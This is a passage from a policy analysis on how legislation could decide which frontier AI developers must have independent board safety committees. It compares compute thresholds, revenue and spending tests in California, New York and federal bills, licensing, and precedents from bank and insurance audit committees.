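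Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September 2026. It would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Standard reports that the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations and requires the department's secretary to adjust that threshold every year. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill also goes against Heim and Koessler's advice that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds, since it combines the strictest requirement of these four measures with the lower threshold.

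### Whether compute still tracks danger

The computer scientist Sara Hooker is the best-known critic of these thresholds. She places them in an old debate in computer science over whether bigger is always better (Hooker, 2024). She concludes that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) and expects fixed thresholds to fail. Cohere, an AI developer with a stake in the rules, makes a similar case briefly in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024).

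Better algorithms are one reason to doubt a threshold based on training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research suggesting that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that rate held, a capability that took 10^26 operations would take a sixteenth as many three years later, or about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold.

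How much this matters depends on the law's purpose. The leading developers have used better algorithms to build stronger models, not to use less compute, so they have stayed above the threshold. The companies that fall below it are mostly followers reaching capabilities the leaders had some years earlier. Efficiency gains therefore do limited harm to the test if the law aims to supervise whoever first builds a dangerous capability, but a fixed threshold will fail within a few years if the law aims to supervise everyone who has it.

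Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, can also produce comparable capabilities with much less compute. This is a bigger problem for a law that regulates models than for one that regulates boards, because a company that distils its own 10^26-operation model is already a frontier developer, and its safety committee could oversee both models. But a company that distils a competitor's model could fall outside the mandate entirely.

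Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute when it runs, such as by letting it reason at length or try a problem many times. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it, which "threatens to break this entire approach". It reproduces a chart in which performance kept improving as run-time compute grew 10,000-fold. The gains have limits, and according to the paper, a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 probably could not make good use of 100,000 times as much compute.

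Adding this compute to the count would be hard because the total would then depend on how each customer used the model. The paper tentatively suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one for some systems. A lower threshold for companies that run their models at very large scale seems workable for a board mandate, since a company knows how much computing capacity it operates even if it can't predict each customer's use.

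Some dangerous models need very little compute. Researchers once set MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, to look for toxic ones instead. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical warfare agents. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Requiring a safety committee at every company above that threshold would affect many small biology firms, and rules on the particular hazard would probably suit them better.

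### How many developers a fixed line would cover

A compute threshold can also cover too many companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects total spending on AI compute and divides it among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. When the paper was published in April 2025, an estimated 30 or so publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP and 2 were above 10^26. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the lower threshold and 81 above the higher one, with wide ranges of 103 to 306 and 45 to 148.

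These figures count models, but a board mandate applies to companies, so if twelve developers had trained all 81 models, the law would require twelve committees. The number of covered companies is likely to rise too. Heim and Koessler cite research showing that the computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. On that trend, the $70 million run of 2024 would cost about $18 million by mid-2028, and a 10^25 run would cost less than $2 million. At that price, an independent board committee could cost a noticeable fraction of what the company spends on training.

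Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It captures a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. But the regulator would have to know how much compute the largest run used, which developers often keep secret.

### Using compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these criticisms but reply that the critics expect too much of a threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes a two-stage system in which compute determines which models are evaluated and the evaluations determine which rules apply to them. Heim and Koessler likewise want compute to trigger notification and risk assessment, and capability tests to determine which safety measures a developer must take. If a threshold is set at the wrong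 level, a regulator can move it or, as in the EU, designate a model that falls below it.

The power to change the compute threshold is probably the most important of these safeguards. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, warns that without updates, a law may soon "cease to cover the conduct or systems policymakers aimed to target". Some writers would automate the updates by measuring "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but there is no agreed way to calculate it.

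The law should probably require a safety committee at the first stage of the two-stage system, before an evaluation has found a dangerous capability. The committee would scrutinise the company by commissioning evaluations, questioning management about them and hearing concerns from staff. If the law required one only after such a finding, management would have made the decisions about training and testing without it. A committee costs more than a notification, which is a reason to wait for evidence that the company's models are dangerous. If the law doesn't wait, the first-stage threshold should be high enough that few companies have to pay for a committee when their models aren't dangerous.

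### Ten developers under the compute test

The table applies both lines to the ten developers as of 1 December 2026. Most entries are estimates, because developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute.

| Developer | Evidence on compute | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Gemini Ultra (2023), estimated at 5 × 10^25 | Yes (estimate) | Very likely (estimate) |
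| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B (2024), 3.8 × 10^25 from published figures | Yes | Likely (estimate) |
| Microsoft | No figure known | Likely (estimate) | Uncertain |
| Amazon | No figure known | Likely (estimate) | Uncertain |
| SpaceX, with xAI | No figure known; xAI was training at the frontier by 2025 | Very likely (estimate) | Very likely (estimate) |
| Anthropic | No figure known; very large computing commitments | Very likely (estimate) | Very likely (estimate) |
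| OpenAI | GPT-4 (2023), estimated at about 2 × 10^25 | Yes (estimate) | Very likely (estimate) |
| Safe Superintelligence | No figure known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral | No figure known; training near the frontier by 2025 | Likely (estimate) | Uncertain |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (2024), 3.3 × 10^24 from published figures | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The estimates for 10^26 depend on how much training compute has grown since the models in the second column. If it kept growing fourfold a year, it grew about tenfold between April 2025 and December 2026. A developer that was at the European threshold in April 2025 and kept pace would now be at the American one. Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI had passed the European threshold by the end of 2024, so they had a head start. DeepSeek's figure comes from applying the formula to V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, and the company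 has released larger models since.

At 10^26 operations, the test probably covers Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. Compared with the listing test, it adds OpenAI but might drop Microsoft and Amazon. Both train their own models and rent computing power to other developers, but renting out computing power does not make a company a frontier developer under SB 53.

A law worded like SB 53 could bind Safe Superintelligence before the company released anything, because the duty begins when training begins. But the regulator might have no way of knowing that the company was covered unless the law required developers or their cloud providers to report large training runs.

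### A permanent committee and a temporary model

A compute threshold for board committees would tie a company's duty to a property of its individual models. Most existing compute-based duties, such as evaluating a model or securing it against theft, apply to one model at a time and can end when the developer retires it. A committee needs staff, a budget and directors with terms of office, so it works badly if the duty to have one keeps starting and stopping.

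A newly listed company has one year to make its audit committee fully independent. If a developer's safety committee had the same grace period, counted from the first day of training, the developer could finish a run of several months and release the model before the committee was fully independent. Congress could instead forbid a company to begin a run above the compute threshold until its committee was in place, much as section 301 makes an audit committee a condition of listing.

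It is harder to say when the duty should end. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained" a frontier model, so a company that trains one keeps that status permanently. Read literally, a board mandate with that wording would bind a company that trained one large model in 2025, deleted it and moved into consulting. It would not cover a company that bought a frontier model and now sells access to it, because that company has not trained one itself.

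If the duty instead depended on having a model above the current compute threshold, it could lapse while the model was still in wide use. Under the FRONTIER Act, a higher threshold applies to obligations that arise after it takes effect, so raising the threshold to 10^27 could release a developer whose 10^26 model had millions of users. A threshold that moved with the largest training run would be even less stable. If it were set at a tenth of that run, a company with a 10^26 model would be covered while the largest run was 9 × 10^26, but not once a competitor trained a model with 2 × 10^27, even though the company's own model would be just as dangerous as before.

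Securities law deals with a similar problem by bringing companies into the system at 2,000 holders but letting them leave only when they have fewer than 300. A compute-based mandate could begin with a company's first training run above the threshold and end only after, say, three years in which the company neither trained nor offered a model above it. The mandate could also cover anyone who acquires such a model and offers it to the public.

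If a developer publishes its model's weights, the parameter values needed to run a copy, other people can go on using the model for decades after the company stops offering it, and no committee can recall it. The legislature would have to decide how long the developer's board should remain responsible for monitoring the consequences.

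## Covering developers by revenue and spending

A legislature can base coverage on a company's revenue or AI spending, so that a permanent committee isn't tied to a model that will be in use only temporarily. California and New York already use revenue to single out the largest developers, and the main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, combines revenue with spending. All three apply these financial tests only to companies that have also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so the tests supplement the compute test rather than replace it.

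### The case for regulating the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that much of the danger comes from a developer's conduct as a whole rather than from the properties of a model, and that rules about models would miss it. For example, a developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard.

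Two models can also pose a serious risk together that neither poses alone. For example, a developer might have a powerful model that can act on its own but lacks secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. A threshold applied to each model separately would leave out the weaker one.

The paper likens AI developers more to banks than to drug companies, because developers keep running and changing their systems after release. A drug company usually can't make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, so American law regulates each drug. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so the law regulates much of finance through the institution, with different requirements for institutions of different sizes.

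Ball and Ramakrishnan also think training compute has become a worse guide to capability. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason before answering, and a far smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations.

Spending is easier for legislators to follow. Frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and according to the paper, only five to ten American firms build them. The paper's sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The leading firms change more slowly than their technology, so the legislature would rarely need to revise the figure. The high threshold also exempts start-ups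 and lets a small regulator concentrate on a few companies.

The argument for regulating companies rather than models is stronger for a board mandate than for most safety rules. A model has no directors, so a legislature that wants independent ones has to regulate the company. Directors can also investigate weak security or poor vetting of staff without being able to evaluate a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a chief risk officer who reports to the board as one possible requirement, but they take no position on it.

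They concede that a spending test could miss a lot if firms well behind the frontier could build dangerous capabilities for much less than $1 billion. They reply that the leading firms would still pose distinctive risks, and that society would need other defences against the rest. As chips get cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more and more companies, while a fixed dollar threshold lets companies below it train larger and larger models.

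### Revenue tests in state law

California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for a "large frontier developer". In Counsel Stack's copy of the law, the term means a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Revenue from outside AI counts too. An affiliate is anyone who, directly or indirectly, controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it.

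The affiliate rule works well for corporate groups. In 2024 xAI had very little revenue, but Elon Musk controlled both it and the social network X, which had revenue well over $500 million. The two were affiliates under California's definition, so xAI would have met a revenue test while it was still a young private company.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Amendments in 2026 replaced this test with California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. The change favours laboratories that spend heavily before they have any revenue.

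Illinois enacted a third law, SB 315, in 2026. It adds an annual independent audit of developers' compliance, starting in 2028 according to Jonathan Tam's *United States*. A Utah bill used the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

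California's law gives directors safety information but doesn't require a board committee. A large developer must publish a safety framework that includes a description of its internal governance practices. It must also give employees an anonymous channel for safety concerns and share what they report with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The law doesn't require any director to be independent or make any director responsible for responding. New York requires similar disclosure. The Illinois audit goes further, but an auditor can only check the arrangements a company has made, and a company can comply fully with a framework that gives its board almost no role.

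### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below them.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months, with affiliates | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model it deploys; report serious incidents, usually within 72 hours |
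| Large frontier developer | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

All three tiers require a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The printed bill gives this figure as "10✖26", which read literally is 260 operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, has the correct number.

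A developer must meet both the spending and revenue conditions to enter a higher tier. The totals cover the preceding 36 months and are recalculated on the first day of each month. The large tier's thresholds average about $333 million a year in spending and $17 million a year in revenue. For the very large tier, the averages are about $3.3 billion and $1.7 billion.

The long window suits a board committee because coverage continues after a training run ends. Suppose a developer with steady sales spends $3 billion on AI development evenly over 36 months and then spends nothing. Its 36-month total stays at or above $1 billion for another two years, so it would have to keep its committee for that long.

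AI spending means amounts "paid or incurred" for AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", regardless of how the developer accounts for them. If a developer buys $900 million of chips for training, the whole price counts at once, even if its accounts spread the cost over five years. The list doesn't include the cost of answering customers' requests. Many data centres are used for both training and answering requests, so a developer would have to divide their cost, and it could lower its total by assigning more of the cost to answering requests.

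The federal bill's definition is also broader than the one in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute, which counts only work towards general-purpose models. The bill counts money spent on software that recommends videos or steers cars. A conglomerate that had trained one frontier model could reach the very large tier mainly through such spending.

Because the bill counts spending on security and evaluation, a developer that has spent $990 million moves up a tier if it then pays $10 million for safety tests. Excluding this spending would avoid this, but it would also give developers a reason to label ordinary training work as evaluation. The amounts involved are probably too small to justify that risk.

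The bill's definition of an affiliate needs fixing because it refers only to control "through an intermediary", while California's also covers direct control. Read literally, the bill's definition leaves out a parent that owns the developer directly. A court would probably resist that reading, but Congress could remove the doubt by copying California's wording.

As with the compute threshold, the Commerce official could raise the revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. This is a weakness because the spending test loosens as computing gets cheaper. If $300 million over three years one day buys the training that costs $1 billion now, only Congress could bring companies spending $300 million into the large tier.

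According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers systems whose training would cost over $100 million at American cloud prices. When an operator offers such a system to others, the bill applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A newly launched system has no revenue from the previous year, so the bill would not cover it at first unless the regulator treated it as a continuation of an older product. Its developer knows least about how it behaves during those first months on the market. A test based on the whole company's revenue avoids this problem.

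### What the bill requires of boards

The bill summary from Trahan's office lists no requirement for a board committee for any tier of developer. The bill deals with governance through disclosure and outside review. A large developer's published framework must describe the internal practices that ensure the company follows it. The annual auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has named senior staff to carry out the framework and given them enough authority. The licensed verification organisation also judges whether a very large developer's "governance policies and practices" are adequate.

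The Commerce Department could perhaps go further by regulation. The bill orders it to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which must address internal governance practices, and the department might try to include an independent safety committee among them. Developers would probably object that Congress would have said so if it had meant to let a department redesign their boards, and they would have a good argument. A legislature that wants these committees should therefore require them in the statute.

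The FRONTIER Act has an obvious place for a board mandate. The bill requires a large developer to retain an auditor that has no financial interest in it, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. But it doesn't say who inside the company chooses the auditor, so management could. Section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley took that choice away from management for financial audits and gave it to the audit committee. Congress could add a short provision to the bill requiring independent directors to appoint the safety auditor, set its pay and receive its report. The provision could use the coverage test, audit requirement and penalties of up to $1 million a day already in the bill.

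### The bill after the November elections

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. In early September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

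Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, taking the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would let states keep more protective laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text had not been released, so this section describes the tiers in the July version.

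If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A Democratic majority may want stricter duties, but President Trump would still have to sign the bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under divided government. Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, joins the House Democratic leadership in January and is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

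### Ten developers under the money tests

The table applies California's revenue test and the two federal tiers to the ten developers as of 1 December 2026. It covers only the revenue and spending conditions and assumes that each company has passed 10^26 operations. Many entries are estimates, because few developers report what they spend on developing AI.

| Developer | Revenue over $500 million in 2025 | Federal large tier | Federal very large tier |
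|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Yes | Yes | Very likely |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Very likely |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Very likely |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Very likely |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Yes | Very likely | Likely |
| Anthropic | Yes | Very likely | Very likely |
| OpenAI | Yes | Very likely | Very likely |
| Safe Superintelligence | No sales known | Probably not | No |
| Mistral | Probably not | Uncertain | No |
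| DeepSeek | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably not |

The first four companies pass easily. Meta, the smallest of them by revenue, took in about $165 billion in 2024. Microsoft, which spends the least of the four on research and development, spent about $30 billion in its 2024 financial year. Microsoft doesn't disclose how much of that went to AI, but a ninth of that amount each year would reach $10 billion over three years.

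SpaceX passes the revenue tests on its satellite business alone. OpenAI's reported sales were about $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13 billion in 2025. Its operating loss of about $13.5 billion in one recent quarter suggests that its development spending reached $10 billion some time ago.

Mistral's annualised sales were only about $400 million in early 2026, so its 2025 total was probably lower. It has raised enough money to spend $1 billion on development but may not have spent that much yet.

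Liang Wenfeng founded both DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer. The fund's income might bring their combined revenue above $500 million, but neither publishes full accounts. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million. This widely quoted figure excludes earlier research and experiments, which the federal bill would count.

Seven of the ten therefore meet the money conditions in California's law and probably in both federal tiers. The laws might still bind only five, because Microsoft and Amazon may not have trained a model above the compute floor. A test based only on spending, like the one in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute, would almost certainly cover both. It would also cover a developer that spent $20 billion on many models, each trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

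### A rich laboratory with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in 2024. The company said it would sell nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence. By spring 2025 investors had put about $3 billion into it, at a valuation of $32 billion.

California's revenue test would leave such a company outside the large category however much it spent. The federal test would too, because it requires more than $50 million in revenue as well as $1 billion in spending. If the laboratory trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would be an ordinary frontier developer under the federal bill. It would have to report serious incidents, and the government could order it to stop in an emergency, but it would have to publish a report only when it deployed a model. It would not need a safety framework or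 an auditor. It also would not have to send the government the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use that large developers must send, though these would be especially useful when a laboratory keeps all its models in-house.

The bill doesn't define "gross revenues", so someone could argue that interest counts. A company that keeps $1 billion in safe investments at 4 per cent earns $40 million a year and would pass $50 million in fifteen months. Accountants don't normally treat interest as revenue for a technology company, so the argument might fail, but a laboratory with billions in the bank couldn't be sure it would. It would be strange if the duty to have independent safety directors depended on whether interest counts as revenue.

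Drafters could cover developers that have no revenue by joining the revenue and spending tests with "or" instead of "and". In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a federal transparency law and suggested thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. A laboratory with no sales would be covered in any year its spending reached the second threshold. Anthropic has since published a blueprint for federal legislation, as have Google and OpenAI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

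An annual spending test could still miss a company that spends $3 billion over four years, at $750 million a year. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month window would cover it if Congress dropped the revenue condition. A company that has spent $1 billion in three years can afford a committee, so it doesn't need a revenue condition, which is usually meant to protect companies that can't afford to comply. If the committee and its advisers cost $5 million a year, that would be about 1.5 per cent of the company's average annual development spending.

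### Anthropic in 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's early years show how far revenue can lag behind capability. Anthropic says its annualised sales rose from nothing to about $100 million during 2023 and to about $1 billion during 2024. An annualised figure is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than the year's actual total. If the annualised figure grew at a steady percentage rate throughout 2024, actual sales for the year would have been about $390 million ($900 million divided by the natural logarithm of 10).

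Anthropic would therefore have fallen below California's $500 million revenue threshold throughout 2024 and 2025, had the test been in force, because it uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. The company would have become a large developer on 1 January 2026. In March 2024 it had already released the Claude 3 models, which competed with the best in the world. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons.

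Few models had passed 10^26 operations by early 2025, so the compute floor might also have excluded Anthropic for part of this period. Even with a lower floor, the revenue test would still have kept the company out of the large tier.

The federal test would have worked much better, because its large tier would probably have covered Anthropic about a year or more before California's test did. On the same assumptions, and counting nothing from 2023, Anthropic's sales would have reached $50 million by about the beginning of May 2024. It is less certain when its development spending reached $1 billion, but it probably did so during 2024, since investors had given or promised it roughly $7 billion by early that year and it was buying computing power on a large scale. Combining a low revenue threshold with a high spending threshold identifies a young developer reasonably well, provided that it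 sells something.

### Timing, corporate groups and private accounts

Calendar-year tests create the longest delays. A developer whose sales pass $500 million in January 2027 becomes large under California's test only in January 2028. The federal bill's monthly count shortens the delay to a few weeks, though a newly large developer then has 90 days to publish its framework and hire an auditor. The sample statute in Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper goes further by counting spending that a developer plans for the current year. Plans are harder to prove than payments, but a company about to spend $1 billion will normally have a budget, and its contracts for chips and data centres will show when it expects to pay. It makes sense for a board mandate to count planned spending, because the committee should be at work before the money is spent.

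Developers might also divide their spending among several companies so that none reaches the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with similar schemes in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, where they look at who controls a group of companies. They add that an attempt would be easy to spot because there are so few frontier developers. They are probably right about deliberate schemes within one group.

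Deals between separate companies are harder to cover. Amazon and Google invested billions of dollars in Anthropic without controlling it, so neither became its affiliate and their revenue didn't count towards its total. Cloud companies also sometimes pay for their shares in a start-up partly with computing credits. If a start-up trains a model on $700 million of these credits, it could claim that it has "paid or incurred" very little. A statute should count the market price of computing that a developer receives from others.

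The objection about private accounts is more serious. Listed companies have to publish audited revenue, but private developers such as OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence don't. Even listed companies seldom report spending on AI development separately from other research spending. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register every year, and private ones to name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of the company. But the registration wouldn't include revenue or spending, and a developer that wrongly decided it was below the threshold wouldn't register at all. The penalty for operating without registration would be $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is trivial for a company that has spent $1 billion.

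Congress could get the figures earlier by requiring every company that trains a model above the compute floor to file a confidential annual statement of its revenue and AI spending. The chief financial officer would sign it, and a false statement would carry a heavy penalty. Private companies already calculate their receipts for tax and show their accounts to investors, so the extra work would mostly be separating spending on AI development from other spending. As with a pure compute test, though, the government would still need a way to learn about a secretive laboratory's training runs.

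## Attaching the duty to a licence, a charter or a designation

A government could make it an offence to train a frontier model without a licence. Secretive laboratories would then have to come forward, so the government would not have to search for them, and the licensing agency could refuse any applicant whose board had no independent safety committee. American banking and insurance law already requires board committees in much this way, including at many companies that have never sold shares to the public.

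A legislature that attaches the duty to a licence still needs a coverage test, because the statute has to define which companies need the licence, by training compute, spending or some other measure. Licensing changes who has to act first and what the government can do to a company that ignores the rule.

### The case for a condition of operating

Licensing makes a board mandate harder to avoid than a listing rule or a compute or spending threshold does. A developer can escape a listing rule by staying private, and one near a threshold can decide for itself that it falls below, which the government may never find out. Under a licensing rule, the developer has to file before it trains, so the agency learns who sits on the committee while it can still object to them. It would also be easier for a prosecutor to prove that a developer trained without a licence than that its committee was negligent.

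Revocation works as a sanction on private companies too. OpenAI had no listing to lose in December 2026, but it could not do business without permission to train and sell models. An agency would rarely use such a drastic penalty, which is why the banking and insurance regulators also have milder ones.

Supporters can also argue that people whom an AI model might harm are in much the same position as the depositors and policyholders these committees protect. Most depositors and policyholders own no shares in their bank or insurer and can't inspect its books, but they would suffer if it failed, so the law requires it to have independent directors.

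### Audit committees at insured banks

Congress required larger banks to have independent audit committees in December 1991, more than ten years before Sarbanes-Oxley, after a wave of bank and thrift failures. The requirement is in section 36 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which applies to institutions with federally insured deposits and assets above a set amount, whether they are owned by one family or publicly listed.

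The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) sets the thresholds. Its *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds* raised them, effective 1 January 2026.

| Bank's total assets | Committee required before 2026 | Committee required now |
|---|---|---|
| Under $500 million | None | None |
| $500 million to $1 billion | Outside directors, most of them independent of management | None |
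| $1 billion to $3 billion | Independent directors only | Outside directors, most of them independent of management |
| $3 billion to $5 billion | Independent directors only, with extra rules for large banks | Outside directors, most of them independent of management |
| Over $5 billion | Independent directors only, with extra rules for large banks | Independent directors only, with extra rules for large banks |

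The eCFR's *Audit committees* defines an outside director as someone who has not been an officer or employee of the bank or an affiliate during the preceding fiscal year. Independence from management is a stricter standard, which the board judges by written criteria. Under the Federal Register's *Annual Independent Audits and Reporting Requirements* (2009), owning 10 per cent or more of a class of voting shares does not automatically disqualify a director. A similar rule would suit AI laboratories whose largest investors expect board seats, but it would also let those investors oversee safety at companies in which they have a financial stake.

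As under Sarbanes-Oxley, the audit committee appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor. At the largest banks, it must include people with banking or financial expertise, have access to its own lawyers and exclude the bank's large customers. A statute could adapt the ban on large customers for AI by keeping cloud companies' executives off the safety committee, because cloud companies own stakes in some of the laboratories that buy their computing power.

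Regulators enforce section 36 with their general powers over banks. They can order a bank to comply, fine it or remove its directors, and in an extreme case the FDIC can end its deposit insurance. The U.S. Code also lets an agency relax the rule by accepting a committee with only a majority of outside directors if the bank has struggled to recruit competent ones. The agency considers the bank's size and whether it has made a good-faith effort to recruit them.

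### How banks responded

Many small banks have found it hard to fill the committee. Rural banks told the FDIC that attracting and keeping people willing and able to serve was increasingly difficult. Frontier developers can recruit nationally and pay well, but they may have a similar problem. Ten developers with four-member committees would need forty directors who understand advanced AI and have no financial ties to the company they oversee, and much of the field works for a developer.

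The audits were a smaller change, because when the rule began in 1993, more than 96 per cent of the covered institutions reported that they already had an annual independent audit, either of the bank or of its parent. In March 2025 about 52 per cent of the banks outside the rule also had one. Some of those banks were following state law or securities law, so the share that chose an audit voluntarily was lower.

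In 2005 the FDIC stopped requiring banks with between $500 million and $1 billion in assets to provide reports on their internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts reliable. *Unintended consequences of the increased asset threshold for FDICIA internal controls* (Jin, Kanagaretnam and Lobo, 2013) is the best-known study of banks released from part of the regime. It followed banks that grew into this range within two years of the change and so were exempt from a requirement they would otherwise have faced. An earlier version reported that these banks grew rapidly, but the researchers had selected them for their growth, so that finding alone does not show that the exemption caused it. The study also does not isolate the effect of having independent directors.

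Drafters who fix a threshold in dollars risk covering a growing share of institutions over time. In 1993 the FDIC's $500 million threshold covered about 1,000 of some 14,000 institutions. By 2025 nearly 40 per cent of banks were above it, according to CSBS, the association of state bank supervisors. The 2026 increase released about 780 banks and brought the number covered back to roughly 1,000. The FDIC will now adjust the thresholds for inflation, normally every two years.

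Konopasek, writing for the accounting firm CBIZ, objected to the change. He argued that the failures of small and mid-sized banks had helped create the need for the 1991 law, and that exempting such banks might encourage them to cut back their controls. Accounting firms earn money from this work, but the history he cites is relevant to AI because a smaller laboratory might also cause serious harm.

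### Audit committees at insurers

States regulate most insurance in the United States, and their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC's model rule on audits is the *Annual Financial Reporting Model Regulation* (2015), usually called the Model Audit Rule. A state must have the rule in place to earn NAIC accreditation, and other states then rely on that state's supervision of its insurers.

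The rule applies to companies through their licences. Ohio's version (State of Ohio, 2026) defines an insurer as an entity licensed under listed chapters of state law. In Alabama, according to the NAIC's *Guide to Compliance* (2021), the rule applies to all licensed insurers except those with under $1 million in direct premiums and fewer than 1,000 policyholders.

In the State of Georgia, the share of an insurer's committee members who must be independent depends on the premiums it wrote or took on from other insurers in the previous calendar year. There is no minimum up to $300 million. Above that, at least half the members must be independent, and above $500 million at least three-quarters. An insurer in the top group can therefore have one member who is not independent on a committee of four, but not on a committee of three, because two out of three is less than 75 per cent.

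Mutual insurers are the clearest evidence that a board mandate can apply to companies that aren't publicly traded. Policyholders own a mutual, which has no shares, but a mutual with $600 million in premiums needs the same proportion of independent committee members as a shareholder-owned insurer of that size. The model rule exempts companies that already comply with the main audit provisions of Sarbanes-Oxley, along with their wholly owned subsidiaries, so its committee requirements mostly affect insurers that securities law doesn't cover.

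A state can fine an insurer that breaks the rule or, in serious cases, suspend or revoke its licence. Georgia's commissioner can also order a more independent committee if an insurer's capital falls too low or its finances become hazardous. After a serious incident, an AI regulator could use the same power to make the developer replace committee members with close ties to management. In Delaware, an insurer with less than $500 million in premiums can ask for a hardship waiver under *18 Del. Admin. Code § 301-14.0*.

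### Risk committees at large financial groups

The risk committee in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is the closest of the three precedents to an AI safety committee. It oversees risks across all of a financial group's operations, and Congress required it after the 2008 crisis to protect the wider financial system. Most of the people it protects are not investors in the group.

Under section 165(h) of the Act, the Federal Reserve must require publicly traded bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) to have risk committees if their assets meet a threshold. Congress set that threshold at $10 billion and raised it to $50 billion in 2018. The Fed decides how many committee members must be independent, and at least one member must have experience managing risk at large, complex firms. The section also covers certain financial companies that are not banks, but only if they are publicly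 traded.

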